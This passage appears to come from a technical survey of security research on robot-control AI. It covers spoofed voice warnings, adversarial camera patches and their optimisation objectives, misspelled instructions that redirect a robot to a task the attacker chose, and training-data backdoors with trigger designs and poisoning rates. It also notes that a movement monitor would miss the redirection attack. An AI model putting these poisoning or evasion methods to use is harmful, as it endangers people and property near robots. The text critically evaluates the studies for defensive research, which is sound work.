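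Steinberg and Gal limit the argument to prompts. It no longer holds if the system can identify where a warning came from, if the camera can show whether the warning is true, or if stopping doesn't depend on the planner.

### Checking who is speaking

Telling the planner to obey only the registered operator barely helped, and on Qwen it raised the stop rate from 84.0% to 94.0%. A planner cannot recognize a voice from a transcript, so the system has to check who is speaking before it converts the speech to text.

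Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, distinguish live speakers from loudspeakers using the ring of microphones in a smart speaker. Their main feature is the spread of the sound across the $N$ microphones,

$$A = \operatorname{std}(\log y_1, \dots, \log y_N),$$

where $y_k$ is the spectrum recorded by microphone $k$. This spread depends on the source of the sound and changes little when the speaker moves around the room. The system was right for 99.84% of their own recordings and 97.78% of another collection. A robot's motors would add noise that a smart speaker doesn't have. The check would also reject legitimate warnings from loudspeakers, such as a talking smoke detector, and accept a person who shouts a false warning in the room.

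Recognizing a particular person is harder. According to *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a few seconds of recorded speech are enough to clone a voice, which makes speaker verification much easier to defeat. Voice authentication also sometimes rejects legitimate users because of noise or variation in their own voices, according to *AuthGlass* (2025), a study of voice authentication on smart glasses. Someone screaming in panic probably sounds unlike their enrollment recording, and a visitor won't have one. Authentication therefore suits orders, which only certain people should give, better than warnings, which anyone should be able to give.

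Railways have faced the same problem with an unauthenticated stop signal. In August 2023, attackers used it to halt at least 20 trains near Szczecin, Poland, and Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* reports that traffic stood still for hours. The Polish infrastructure ministry (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025) expects a coded signal over digital radio to eliminate such misuse and plans to equip about 13,800 km of line. By February 2026, the rollout had reached roughly 1,500 km, according to PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową* (2026).

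Trains on the old system stop first, and staff check the alarm afterwards. The head of the rail operator told Radio Kraków that the dispatcher and the driver contact each other at once, and that after a false alarm the trains continue within minutes. A household robot could likewise pause first and then check with its owner through an app. This makes each false alarm less disruptive without making real ones easier to miss. But an attacker who repeats the warning every few minutes can still keep the robot idle.

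### Checking the warning against the camera

A camera image can show that some warnings are false, but not those about gas or something behind the robot. Models also use the image unreliably. Instructing them to compare the warning with the camera image lowered Gemini's stop rate from 71.0% to 13.0% but raised InternVL's from 45.0% to 71.0%.

Warnings can also appear on signs and notes that the robot's camera sees. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, studied planners that read such text. A filter that removed all of it blocked every misleading message but also every helpful one. They then split the work between three model calls, which takes longer than using one. The first call transcribes the text, the second judges whether it is a legitimate constraint or an attempt to divert the robot, and the third plans the action. Misleading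 messages then succeeded about 3% of the time, while most models still followed more than 95% of the helpful ones.

This doesn't show that the trade-off can be avoided, because the misleading and helpful messages differed in content. The misleading ones mostly gave the robot a new task, such as throwing a credit card in the bin, while the helpful ones were warnings, for instance about wet paint. A judge that accepts warnings and rejects new tasks would do very well on this test and still accept every false warning.

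Chang and colleagues come closer to that problem in a demonstration with a small robot arm. An artwork with the words "stop look around" made the unprotected planner refuse a legitimate request, but the planner with the judge ignored the words. The unprotected planner had ignored a handwritten note about wet paint. A false note about wet paint would be a harder test, because nothing in the image would show that it was false.

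Other sensors could help check warnings that the camera cannot. A motor's temperature reading would show that a report of overheating was false, but Steinberg and Gal's planner had no access to one. If such readings reach the planner as text, they need protection too, or an attacker could fake both the warning and the reading that confirms it. For this reason, *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) treats the text that describes a robot's surroundings as a separate security boundary.

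### A stop that does not go through the planner

A sentence in an audio log cannot trigger or block an industrial robot's emergency stop or protective stop. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists failure rates equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 35 million hours for the emergency stop and 5.6 million hours for the protective stop.

With such a stop in place, a developer can tell the planner to ignore anonymous voices with much less risk, because people near the robot have another way to halt it. An attacker can press the button too, but only from within reach. The planner would still ignore some real warnings from people who can't use the button, such as someone calling from the next room or perhaps a person whose hand is trapped. Steinberg and Gal suggest a dedicated classifier outside the language model for such cases, though they have not tested one. It would need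 audio or other sensor data, because real and false warnings can have the same words, and a classifier that reads only the transcript could not tell them apart any better than the planner can.

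## Inputs that change the direction and size of movements

Some attacks keep the robot moving but corrupt the direction or size of its movements, so that the arm misses an object or closes its gripper on nothing. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenVLA, is the basis for much of this work. It placed a colorful patch covering 5% of the image in the camera's view. The attacker has white-box access and optimizes one patch over many recorded images, skewing and rotating it at random so that it tolerates changes in viewpoint.

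### Why choosing the wrong bin may not matter

The standard attack on an image classifier makes the correct answer unlikely. If $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct bin $y$, the attacker looks for the patch $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; -\log p_y(x+\delta).$$

Any incorrect bin satisfies this objective. In the earlier example, the arm's range for x is −80 to 80 mm and the correct movement is 21 mm, which falls in bin 161. Moving all the probability to bin 162 counts as a success, although it changes the movement by only 0.6 mm.

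### Three objectives

Wang, Han and colleagues therefore wrote objectives that depend on the movement and not just on the bin.

**Farthest bound.** For each chosen dimension, the attacker picks the end of the range that lies farther from the correct value. In the example this is −80 mm, which is 101 mm away, while the other end is only 59 mm away. The attack then works on the average of all bins, weighted by their probabilities:

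$$y_{\text{soft}} = \sum_{k} p_k(x+\delta)\, b_k, \qquad \min_{\delta}\; (y_{\text{soft}} - y_{\text{far}})^2.$$

Here $b_k$ is the position of bin $k$ on a scale from 1/256 to 1, and $y_{\text{far}}$ is the chosen end of the range. If all the probability is on the correct bin, 161, the loss is 0.396. Moving it to the neighboring bin 160 lowers the loss only to 0.391, while moving it to bin 0 lowers the loss to zero, so the optimization can keep reducing the loss by moving probability farther from the correct bin. However, the average position can be misleading because the robot executes the most probable bin. If bin 161 has 51% of the probability and bin 0 has 49%, the average has moved about halfway to bin 0, but the arm still makes the correct movement.

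**Opposite direction.** This objective looks at x, y and z together. Let $u$ be the intended movement and $v$ the one predicted with the patch in view. The attacker minimizes

$$0.8\,\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} + 0.2\,\frac{1}{\|u-v\|}.$$

The first fraction is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and intended movements. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores length, so a tiny step backwards scores as well as a large one. The second fraction penalizes predictions close to the intended movement, but it shrinks quickly as the distance between them grows.

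In a **forced-value** attack, the attacker chooses a bin $t$ for one or more action dimensions and minimizes $-\log p_t(x+\delta)$, the ordinary training loss with $t$ as a false label.

### Measuring how far an action deviates

A failed task does not show how wrong the movements were, so Wang, Han and colleagues introduced the normalized action discrepancy (NAD). It divides the error in each dimension by the largest error possible there and averages over the $n$ dimensions under attack:

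$$\text{NAD} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{e_1}{m_1} + \dots + \frac{e_n}{m_n}\right).$$

Here $e_i$ is the distance between the predicted and the correct value in dimension $i$, and $m_i$ is the distance from the correct value to the farther end of the range, which is 101 mm in the example.

| Commanded movement | Error | NAD |
|---|---|---|
| 21.6 mm (neighboring bin) | 0.6 mm | 0.6% |
| 0 mm | 21 mm | 20.8% |
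| 42 mm | 21 mm | 20.8% |
| 79.7 mm | 58.7 mm | 58.1% |
| −79.7 mm | 100.7 mm | 99.7% |

A NAD of 21% can therefore mean either that the hand doesn't move along x at all or that it moves twice as far as it should. The measure also doesn't show whether errors cancel out or add up over several steps.

### Results in simulation

Each of the four LIBERO suites has its own fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. Wang, Han and colleagues optimized their patches on the version for the long-task suite and tested them on all four, with 500 episodes per suite. They placed each patch where it did not cover the robot or any object.

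| Objective | Dimensions attacked | Tasks failed (%) | NAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | | 23.5 | |
| Random noise patch | | 28.3 | |
| Misclassification | x | 99.8 | 14.1 |
| Misclassification | x, y, z | 99.5 | 11.4 |
| Farthest bound | x | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Farthest bound | x, y, z | 100 | 17.9 |
| Opposite direction | x, y, z | 89.7 | 14.5 |

The ordinary misclassification attack caused almost as many failures here as the farthest-bound attack. Its NAD of 14.1% would correspond to 14 mm in the example, or about 23 bins. The patch evidently pushed the model well past the neighboring bins, although the objective did not require this.

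The specialized objective made more difference when the patch was optimized on other data. In a second experiment, Wang, Han and colleagues optimized patches on the original OpenVLA with real-world images from BridgeData V2, then tested them in LIBERO. They call this the physical setup, but the robot was still simulated. Misclassification along x now had a failure rate of 60.8% on the Object suite and 64.8% on Goal, compared with 98.8% and 92.6% for the farthest-bound attack. The opposite-direction attack had an average failure rate of 70.7% across the four suites.

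The strongest attack reached a NAD of only 21.0% in the main experiment, about what the example arm would show if it stood still along x. A moderate error at every step is therefore enough to make the arm fail every task, even if it never moves at full speed in the wrong direction.

### Forcing a dimension to zero

In their main test of the forced-value attack, Wang, Han and colleagues set the target to 0. The attack then resembles a partial freeze, because the hand loses most of its movement along one axis while the other dimensions stay free. When they targeted x, the range of motion along x shrank. Some slow drift may remain because OpenVLA's normalized zero is the midpoint of each range, which is not necessarily zero movement.

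| Dimension forced to 0 | Failed, patch from LIBERO (%) | Failed, patch from BridgeData V2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 99.5 | 68.7 |
| y | 99.8 | 84.2 |
| z | 99.3 | 51.0 |
| Rotation about x | 67.6 | 58.6 |
| Rotation about y | 98.2 | 68.8 |
| Rotation about z | 93.2 | 51.2 |
| Gripper | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| x, y and z | 100 | 86.6 |

Rotation about x stands out in the first column. Wang, Han and colleagues say this dimension is redundant because, for instance, the hand does not need to turn about that axis to pick up a bowl. This explanation fits the Object suite, where only 37.4% of tasks failed, but it fits the Spatial suite badly. The same attack made 94.0% of the Spatial tasks fail, although every one of them is to put a bowl on a plate.

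The patch probably also disturbed action dimensions it did not target. The objective does not keep the other six outputs correct, and OpenVLA predicts its tokens one after another, so a changed token can alter later ones. The patch's position, which differs between suites, may also matter. Even random noise raised the failure rate from 15.3% to 28.8% on Spatial, but it added at most about three points on the other suites.

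In the paper's supplement, Wang, Han and colleagues also forced x toward half or all of its range in either direction. The predictions were on average within 0.05 to 0.13 of these targets on the scale from −1 to 1, or roughly 4 to 11 mm for the example arm, so an attacker can command something near the largest possible step. These attacks made 74.2% to 87.8% of tasks fail, compared with 99.5% for a target of zero, so an attacker who only wants the robot to fail gains nothing by forcing large movements.

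### The test on a real arm

Wang, Han and colleagues then tested a farthest-bound patch on a UR10e industrial arm with a single fixed webcam. The tasks included putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright. Over 100 trials, the attack succeeded just over 43% of the time, and the arm moved erratically in those cases.

They counted only tasks that the robot could do without the patch, so the 43% should include few failures that would have happened anyway. With 100 trials, the statistical uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way. They do not report a control with a harmless picture in the same place. This would have been useful because an ordinary picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 points in simulations by Han and colleagues. Still, the patch worked on a real camera without being adapted to it, which most attacks on VLAs have not been shown to do.

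### Why other tokenizers resist these objectives

OpenVLA's action format suits these attacks unusually well because each dimension has its own token and the bins are in the same order as the movements, so an average over bins is meaningful. In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues tried the same three attacks on two other models. Their results for the opposite-direction attack on OpenVLA differ slightly from the original ones, so they apparently ran these attacks themselves. The table gives the percentage of LIBERO tasks that failed.

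| Attack | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest bound | 100 | 39.5 | not applicable |
| Opposite direction | 94.2 | 43.6 | not applicable |
| Forced value | 100 | 54.7 | 24.8 |

SpatialVLA encodes the whole translation as a single token, so an attacker who wants to reverse movement along x has to replace that token. Tokens with consecutive numbers can stand for movements in quite different directions, so gradually pushing the output from one bin to the next, which works on OpenVLA, does not steadily increase the error.

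In π0-FAST, a token stands for a group of frequency coefficients that affect the whole action chunk. An average of token numbers therefore has no physical meaning, and the first two objectives are undefined in their original form. The forced-value attack still applies because it needs only a list of target tokens, but the list has to decode into a valid chunk, and a token at a given position no longer controls a given dimension.

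Li and colleagues attribute the differences to the tokenizers and suggest that simple binning makes a model easier to attack. Their comparison can't establish this because the three models also differ in their vision encoders, language models and training data. Other attacks also don't fit the pattern. For example, Han and colleagues' patch, which targets the resulting action values, made π0-FAST fail every task. A complicated tokenizer seems to obstruct objectives written for a simple one, but an attacker can write a different objective.

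The patches also transfer poorly between models. When Wang, Han and colleagues pasted patches made for OpenVLA into the input images of LLaRA, another VLA, LLaRA's failure rate rose by only 1 to 15 percentage points, depending on the patch and the difficulty of the tasks.

### Failures that would have happened anyway

*AttackVLA* computes the success rate of these three attacks as 1 minus the share of tasks completed. If a policy fails a quarter of its tasks without any attack, even a blank patch would have a success rate of 25%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish such failures from those the attack caused.

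A better measure counts only the tasks the attack broke. If $S_{\text{clean}}$ and $S_{\text{attack}}$ are the success rates without and with the patch, it is

$$\frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{attack}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Excluding the tasks that OpenVLA fails without an attack changes the result only slightly. The opposite-direction attack in the original study lowered task success from 76.5% to 10.3%. The raw failure rate under attack was therefore 89.7%, while the attack broke 87% of the tasks that the model could otherwise do.

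*AttackVLA* does not report how often the unmodified π0-FAST succeeds, but Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured a success rate of 85.5% on LIBERO. If the rate was the same in *AttackVLA*, the forced-value attack caused failures on only about 12% of the tasks the model would otherwise complete, half of what the table suggests.

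SpatialVLA's average failure rates depend heavily on LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks, where 83% to 99% of tasks failed under attack. Without that suite, the three averages fall to 25%, 28% and 40%. Li and colleagues also planted backdoors in copies of SpatialVLA, and those copies failed 77% to 86% of the LIBERO-10 tasks with no trigger present. The backdoors may have made the copies worse, so these figures aren't a proper baseline, but the suite was clearly hard for the model.

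The same doubt applies to their test on a real Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST. With a printed forced-value patch in the scene, 42.5% of trials failed, and in one the arm crashed into a trash can. A copy of the model with a dormant backdoor failed 40% of its trials on the same arm. Without the attacked model's failure rate in an unpatched scene, the 42.5% is weak evidence that the patch had any effect.

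### Attacks on the vision encoder

An attacker can avoid dealing with the action format by attacking an earlier stage of the model. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) optimizes patches to change the vision encoder's output as much as possible and disturb its relation to the words of the instruction. The attacker needs the encoder's parameters but not those of the rest of the model.

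OpenVLA failed every task with such a patch in view. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that outputs continuous action chunks, failed 64.8% of tasks on average, compared with 2.8% without a patch and 14.3% with random noise. π0 failed 46.1%, compared with 14.7% without a patch and 19.4% with random noise. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a wrist camera, and Xu and colleagues put a separate patch in each view. They suspect that the additional view makes the models more robust, especially π0, which was trained with wrist images from the start.

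Both research groups noticed that their patches look like parts of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoders have overfitted to the arm's appearance, because the arm fills a large part of nearly every training image. If they are right, a patch may work partly by causing a wrong estimate of the arm's position, though neither group tested this.

Xu and colleagues also retrained OpenVLA's encoder to produce the same output with and without a patch. This lowered the failure rate from 100% to 65.8% under their own attack and from 97.4% to 78.3% under the farthest-bound attack, but raised it by 1.5 percentage points on clean images.

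### Does flow matching remove the weakness?

Results like those for π0 suggested that flow-matching policies might be naturally robust. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, showed that an attack designed for them can succeed almost every time. They optimized a patch to change the velocity that the network predicts in the first of its ten denoising steps:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(\epsilon, o^{+}) - v_\theta(\epsilon, o) \big\|^2,$$

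where $\epsilon$ is the starting noise, $o$ the policy's normal input and $o^{+}$ the same input with the patch.

The patch sits over the gripper in the wrist camera's image. It measures 32 by 32 pixels (2% of the image) for π0 and 64 by 64 (8%) for π0.5. For each model, a single patch optimized on the Spatial suite was used for all tasks. The table shows the percentage of solvable tasks that each kind of patch caused to fail, averaged over the four suites and three optimization runs.

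| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Farthest bound | 13.2 | 30.5 |
| Vision encoder (64 by 64 pixels for both models) | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| First denoising step | 99.8 | 99.3 |

An error in the first step matters because every later step starts from the previous step's result. When Tae and Lee showed the network the patch in only one early step, the deviation first shrank and then grew about threefold, although the remaining steps used the clean image. Patches optimized against any one of the first six steps made nearly all tasks fail, while those optimized against one of the last four made almost none fail.

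Optimizing against several steps at once made the attack weaker. With the first three steps as the target, a patch for π0 broke 77.5% of tasks, and with the first five it broke 79.7%. Tae and Lee explain this by conflicting gradients: the pixel change that most disturbs the first step partly undoes the disturbance of the last. But they also find that the first step's gradient agrees well with those of its immediate neighbors, so the conflict should be mild for the first three steps, where the attack had already lost over 20 points. The results also varied widely between optimization runs. (*FlowHijack*, a 2026 attack on the same process that plants a backdoor during training, needs a wide range of early steps, according to Tae and Lee.)

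The attacked arm kept moving but grasped too early. In the five episodes that Tae and Lee examined closely, it closed its gripper within seven control steps, compared with about step 46 without the patch. It then traveled 40.6 cm on average without coming closer than 18.6 cm to the object. The NAD for π0 was only 8.5%, although nearly every task failed. The average over seven dimensions hides this kind of error, because even a completely reversed gripper command adds only one seventh, or 14 percentage points. (The figure is not comparable with the 21% for OpenVLA, since Tae and Lee measured the deviation from the policy's own unpatched output and not from a recorded demonstration.)

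They conclude that flow-matching models seemed robust because earlier attacks ignored the denoising steps. Their table gives some reason to doubt that this is the full explanation. On π0.5, the farthest-bound attack broke 34.7% of Spatial tasks, with a standard deviation of 46.2 over three runs. A spread that large would arise if one patch broke nearly all the tasks and the other two broke almost none. An attack on the final action may therefore be able to break a flow-matching model but usually fail to find a patch that does so.

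A second study, *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It compares two attacks that slightly change every pixel of π0.5's camera input. One targets only the final action, and the other also targets the velocities along the way. The table shows how many percentage points each attack took off the success rate on one task from the Spatial suite.

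| Perturbation budget | Final action only | Final action and all denoising steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 98 | 98 |
| 2/255 | 87 | 91 |
| 1/255 | 17 | 38 |

The simpler attack was sufficient at 3/255, so including the denoising steps helped mainly at the smallest budget. Pan and colleagues saw this benefit even though they used all the steps. More steps may hurt when one patch has to work on every image and help when the attacker computes a new change for each image, but nobody has tested the two approaches side by side.

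The attack's effect also depended on the task. On two other Spatial tasks, the combined attack lowered success by 35 and 47 points at 2/255, and by at most 5 points at 1/255. Random noise at 3/255 had no effect on the main task.

Pan and colleagues assume a powerful attacker who rewrites every frame and runs 40 rounds of optimization for each new prediction, which the policy makes after every five actions. A real robot would not pause while the optimization runs. Tae and Lee's patch needs no computation once it is in place, but they tested it only by pasting it into simulated images. The attacker also needs the parameters of the exact model. A patch made for π0 caused at most 8.9% of π0.5's tasks to fail, and one made for π0.5 caused 24.7% of π0's tasks to fail.

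Models without action tokens are therefore still vulnerable. Attacks that target particular tokens no longer work, so the attacker needs another objective. But the robot's movement still depends on the camera image, and the attacker can compute gradients through the network that connects the two. The evidence comes from white-box attacks on π0 and π0.5 in simulation. How a printed patch would affect either model on a real arm is unknown.

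### Rewording the instruction

An attacker can also corrupt a robot's movements by editing its text instructions, without changing the image. In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to make these edits. It can swap words, introduce typing errors or add clauses, changing up to 200 characters. The attacker is black-box and learns only from the episodes its edits produce. One version was trained to make tasks fail, another to make episodes longer, and a third to cause more constraint violations (collisions, excessive forces, exceeded joint limits and abnormally large actions).

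They trained the editor against π0.5 and tested it on six models, including π0, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5, using tasks the editor had not seen. The table shows the average over the models without and with the attack. Each column shows results for the version of the editor trained for that goal.

| Suite | Tasks completed (%) | Actions per episode | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6 → 86.7 | 127 → 248 | 601 → 638 |
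| Object | 97.8 → 88.9 | 149 → 210 | 685 → 680 |
| Goal | 100 → 51.1 | 104 → 263 | 272 → 704 |
| Long | 82.2 → 66.7 | 355 → 408 | 913 → 1,269 |

Overall, task success fell by 20.6 points, episodes became 55% longer and violations rose by 33%. Most of the effect comes from the Goal suite, where all tasks share one scene and the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. In the other suites, the image alone is often enough to identify the task. Some edits may also change the instruction's meaning, for example by replacing an object's attribute, so a robot that correctly follows the new wording would be counted as failing.

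The longer episodes correspond to about five extra seconds of motion at 20 commands per second. The robot could be taking detours to the goal, or it could be failing more often. A LIBERO episode normally ends when the robot succeeds or runs out of steps, so each additional failure also lengthens the average. Separating the two effects would require comparing only successful episodes.

The violation count should also be read with caution. Without an attack, the models averaged 618 violations per episode, more than three per action, while completing nearly all their tasks, so the count evidently includes a lot of ordinary contact. Longer episodes also leave more time for violations. In some cases the attack reduced violations, as with InternVLA-M1, which went from 476 to 130 per episode on Spatial. The samples are also small, with 15 episodes per model and suite.

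Training the editor made its attacks only slightly stronger. In a direct comparison, the trained editor lowered task success by 16.7 points, while GPT-5 mini, given the same editing tools but no training, lowered it by 14.5. The trained editor changed fewer than half as many characters, which makes its edits harder to notice.

### Sending the robot to a different goal

Puthumanaillam and colleagues used typing errors to make the robot complete a task the attacker chose. In their main example, the robot is told to put the bowl on the stove, but when "stove" is misspelled as "staove", it puts the bowl on the plate. The altered text must not mention the plate or contain any correction, and a reader should still understand it as the original command.

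To find such a text, they first record which actions the model chooses under the original instruction and under an open instruction to perform the attacker's task. They then score candidate misspellings by how closely the resulting actions match the second set, run the best ones in simulation, add the images from those runs to the collection and search again. The repetition is necessary because the altered instruction changes the movement and thereby the images that the policy sees next. They bound the final deviation from the attacker's goal by

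$$\|s_K - s_K^\star\| \le L_u \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \alpha^{K-1-k}\,\epsilon_k.$$

Here $s_K$ is the final state under the altered text, $s_K^\star$ is the final state of a run that achieves the attacker's goal, and $\epsilon_k$ is the difference between the two runs' actions at prediction $k$. $L_u$ describes how strongly an action affects the state, and $\alpha$ describes how much a deviation grows from one prediction to the next. With $\alpha = 1.1$ and 40 predictions, an error in the first prediction has about 41 times the weight of the same error in the last.

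The attack typically changed two to five characters and succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of episodes across nine models, which cover all the common output formats. It succeeded in 91.8% of episodes on OpenVLA, 95.6% on π0-FAST and 97.5% on π0.5, which has a flow-matching head. The rate was lowest on VLA-0, which writes its actions as ordinary text. By contrast, RoboGCG, an earlier text attack that tries to force specific actions, succeeded in 79.1% of trials on OpenVLA in *AttackVLA* but in none on π0-FAST.

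These rates don't show how often any single misspelling works, because Puthumanaillam and colleagues searched for a new text for each episode, with the starting positions fixed, and counted the episode as a success if they found one that worked. They also included only episodes in which the model could perform both the original task and the attacker's. An attacker in a real kitchen would need a text that works from positions the search never tried. The attack also worked on a small SO-100 arm, where the success rate on the original task fell sharply.

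Unlike with every patch described above, the arm reaches, grasps, carries and releases normally, in steps of ordinary size, and only the destination is wrong. A monitor that looks for erratic or unusually large movements would not detect this attack.

The text is easier to clean than an image, however. On the Goal suite, where the attack redirected π0.5 in 95.1% of episodes, removing punctuation lowered the rate to 58.3% and correcting the spelling lowered it to 31.8%. Replacing each instruction with the most similar one from a list of known tasks lowered it to 7.4%, and the robot kept 94.2% of its normal success rate. This method suits a robot with a fixed set of jobs. A household robot that accepts any request has no such list, and if it were given one, the method would replace any request outside the list with a different task, even without an attacker.

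## Hidden triggers that open the gripper or bend a path

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the model, usually by poisoning its training data, so that it misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears and works normally otherwise. Adversarial patches and misspelled instructions work without altering the model. The trigger can be an object in the scene, a phrase in the instruction or, in *State Backdoor* (2026), the robot's initial state. *BadVLA* (2025), the first backdoor attack on VLAs, only made the robot fail its task, but later attacks let the attacker choose what it does instead.

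### Why a backdoor can be precise

An attacker who can only alter inputs has to find an image that makes the existing network output the wrong action, and the image has to keep working while the arm moves and the view changes. A backdoor attacker can instead teach the network the wrong behavior. The developer trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations and unknowingly minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^\ast \mid o^{+}, \ell^{+})\big],$$

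where $o^{+}$ and $\ell^{+}$ are the observation and instruction, at least one of which contains the trigger, and $a^\ast$ is the action the attacker wants. The poisoned demonstrations can show an entire task from approach to release, so the robot learns to use its camera to carry out the attacker's task, just as it does for its normal ones. As Li and colleagues point out in *AttackVLA*, a model can even learn an action this way that it could not perform before. The misspelled instructions of Puthumanaillam and colleagues also made robots complete a chosen task, but only one the model had already mastered.

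The clean demonstrations keep normal performance high, so a test without the trigger is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

### Opening the gripper

The simplest targeted backdoor forces a single command. In *DropVLA*, first released as TabVLA, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) made OpenVLA open its gripper while it was carrying an object. They added a red circle to the camera image in a few demonstrations and changed the gripper's label from closed (+1) to open (−1) for the next eight steps.

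One wrong value matters more here than in the other dimensions, where the policy can correct a small error after the next image. The gripper command has only two meanings, and an object in a two-finger grip stays up only as long as

$$2\mu F \ge mg,$$

where $F$ is the force of each finger, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction, $m$ the object's mass and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. For an object of 0.5 kg and $\mu = 0.5$, each finger must press with about 5 newtons. When the fingers lose contact, the force is zero and the object falls $\tfrac12 g t^2$. That is 1.2 cm in one control period at 20 Hz, but 78 cm in the 0.4 seconds that a chunk of eight actions lasts. If only one command is wrong, slow fingers may close again before they have let go. If the whole chunk is wrong, the correct command arrives when there is nothing left to hold.

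The attack needed very little poisoned data. The lowest poisoning rate, 0.31%, corresponds to about one of the 432 training demonstrations. At that rate, the gripper still opened in 98.7% of trials with the trigger, and the model kept 99% of its normal success rate.

A phrase in the instruction was a less reliable trigger. It worked every time at a poisoning rate of 5%, but at 0.31% its success rate averaged 31% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 53 points. One run near 92% and two near zero would give these values, so in each run the model apparently either learned the trigger or didn't learn it at all.

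Xu, Li and colleagues report that the gripper reacted within 7 to 9 milliseconds, but the real time was probably longer. Their figure assumes 500 steps per second, and they limit an episode to 220 steps, which would leave 0.44 seconds to pick up a bowl and put it on a plate. If the steps are policy commands at LIBERO's usual 20 Hz, the reaction took about four steps, or 0.2 seconds. This is roughly the average wait for the next prediction when the trigger appears at a random point in an eight-step action chunk.

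The trigger's position mattered much more than its appearance. Changing its shape, size or opacity made almost no difference, but moving the circle to the center of the image lowered the success rate of the image-only backdoor from 99.5% to 0.5%. This may explain why the attack succeeded in only 20% of 200 trials on a real Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST. The trigger in those trials was a blue cube, and its position in the image shifted as the camera's viewpoint changed. *AttackVLA* reports the same 20% for TabVLA on the same type of arm and model. *DropVLA*'s six authors all worked on *AttackVLA* too, so this is probably the same experiment and not a replication.

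### Carrying out a different task

Li and colleagues developed BackdoorVLA to make a robot carry out a whole sequence of actions. The trigger combines an object, such as a popcorn container, with the word "magic" in the instruction. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations by replacing the correct actions with a sequence from another task. The table shows how often, in percent, the trigger produced the chosen sequence, and how many ordinary tasks the same models completed without the trigger.

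| Model | Object | Spatial | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Average | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 100 | 90.0 | 92.2 | 19.2 | 75.35 | 87.63 |
| SpatialVLA | 87.8 | 53.3 | 44.4 | 21.0 | 51.63 | 61.00 |
| π0-FAST | 56.7 | 82.2 | 10.0 | 44.0 | 48.23 | 75.50 |

The average over the three models is 58.4%. The paper's introduction gives about 43% for π0-FAST, which would lower the average to 56.7%. Weak general ability explains some of the low values. SpatialVLA completed only 19% of ordinary LIBERO-10 tasks, so its 21% on the attacker's sequences is about as high as one could expect. But OpenVLA completed 76.6% of the ordinary tasks in that suite and only 19.2% of the attacker's sequences. Li and colleagues attribute this to the suite having varied tasks and few demonstrations of them.

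The word alone was more effective than the two-part trigger, producing the chosen sequence in 66.7% of trials. The object alone produced it in 46.2%.

On a real Franka arm running π0-FAST, the attack made the robot put a piece of fried chicken in the trash or on a plate, depending on the version of the model. The attack succeeded in 50% of trials, while the robot completed 60% of its ordinary tasks without the trigger.

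BackdoorVLA did much worse when Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned only 1% of the demonstrations for a comparison in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. The attack was meant to make the robot pick up the trigger object and place it on a plate, which happened in 15.5% of trials on average over four models. Li and colleagues still measured 61% on OpenVLA with 2% poisoning, so the different target task may explain part of the drop. The arm nearly always approached the trigger object and usually failed later. On OpenVLA-OFT, the success rate fell by 45 percentage points between releasing the object and having it rest stably on the plate.

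Huang and colleagues' own method reached 78.2%. It first optimizes the trigger object's appearance, size and position, then trains the clean and malicious behaviors in separate sets of added weights and merges them. After training on two poisoned demonstrations alongside 200 clean ones per task, a real arm running π0.5 completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its original task in 72. Disrupting a robot is therefore easier than controlling it, even with a backdoor, although this model also failed 40% of its tasks when no trigger was present.

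### Drift within an action chunk

*SILENT DRIFT* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, January 2026) presents a backdoor that adds a small error to each movement as the robot's hand approaches an object. The backdoor exploits the combination of relative movements and action chunks.

With relative movements, the position after each step is $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$. If the backdoor adds an error $\delta_t$ to each movement $u_t$, the hand's deviation after a chunk of $K$ steps is

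$$E_K = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \delta_t.$$

A constant error $\delta$ in each relative action grows to $K\delta$ over a chunk of $K$ actions. The policy uses no new image until the chunk ends, so it cannot detect the deviation. If the model output absolute positions instead, an error of 1 mm in every target would leave the hand 1 mm off, however long the chunk.

Suppose the chunk has 16 steps, the number π0 executes per prediction on its 20 Hz arms, and each step moves the hand 1 mm too far left. After 0.8 seconds the hand is 16 mm off, which may be enough for a finger to hit the rim of a cup instead of closing around the cup.

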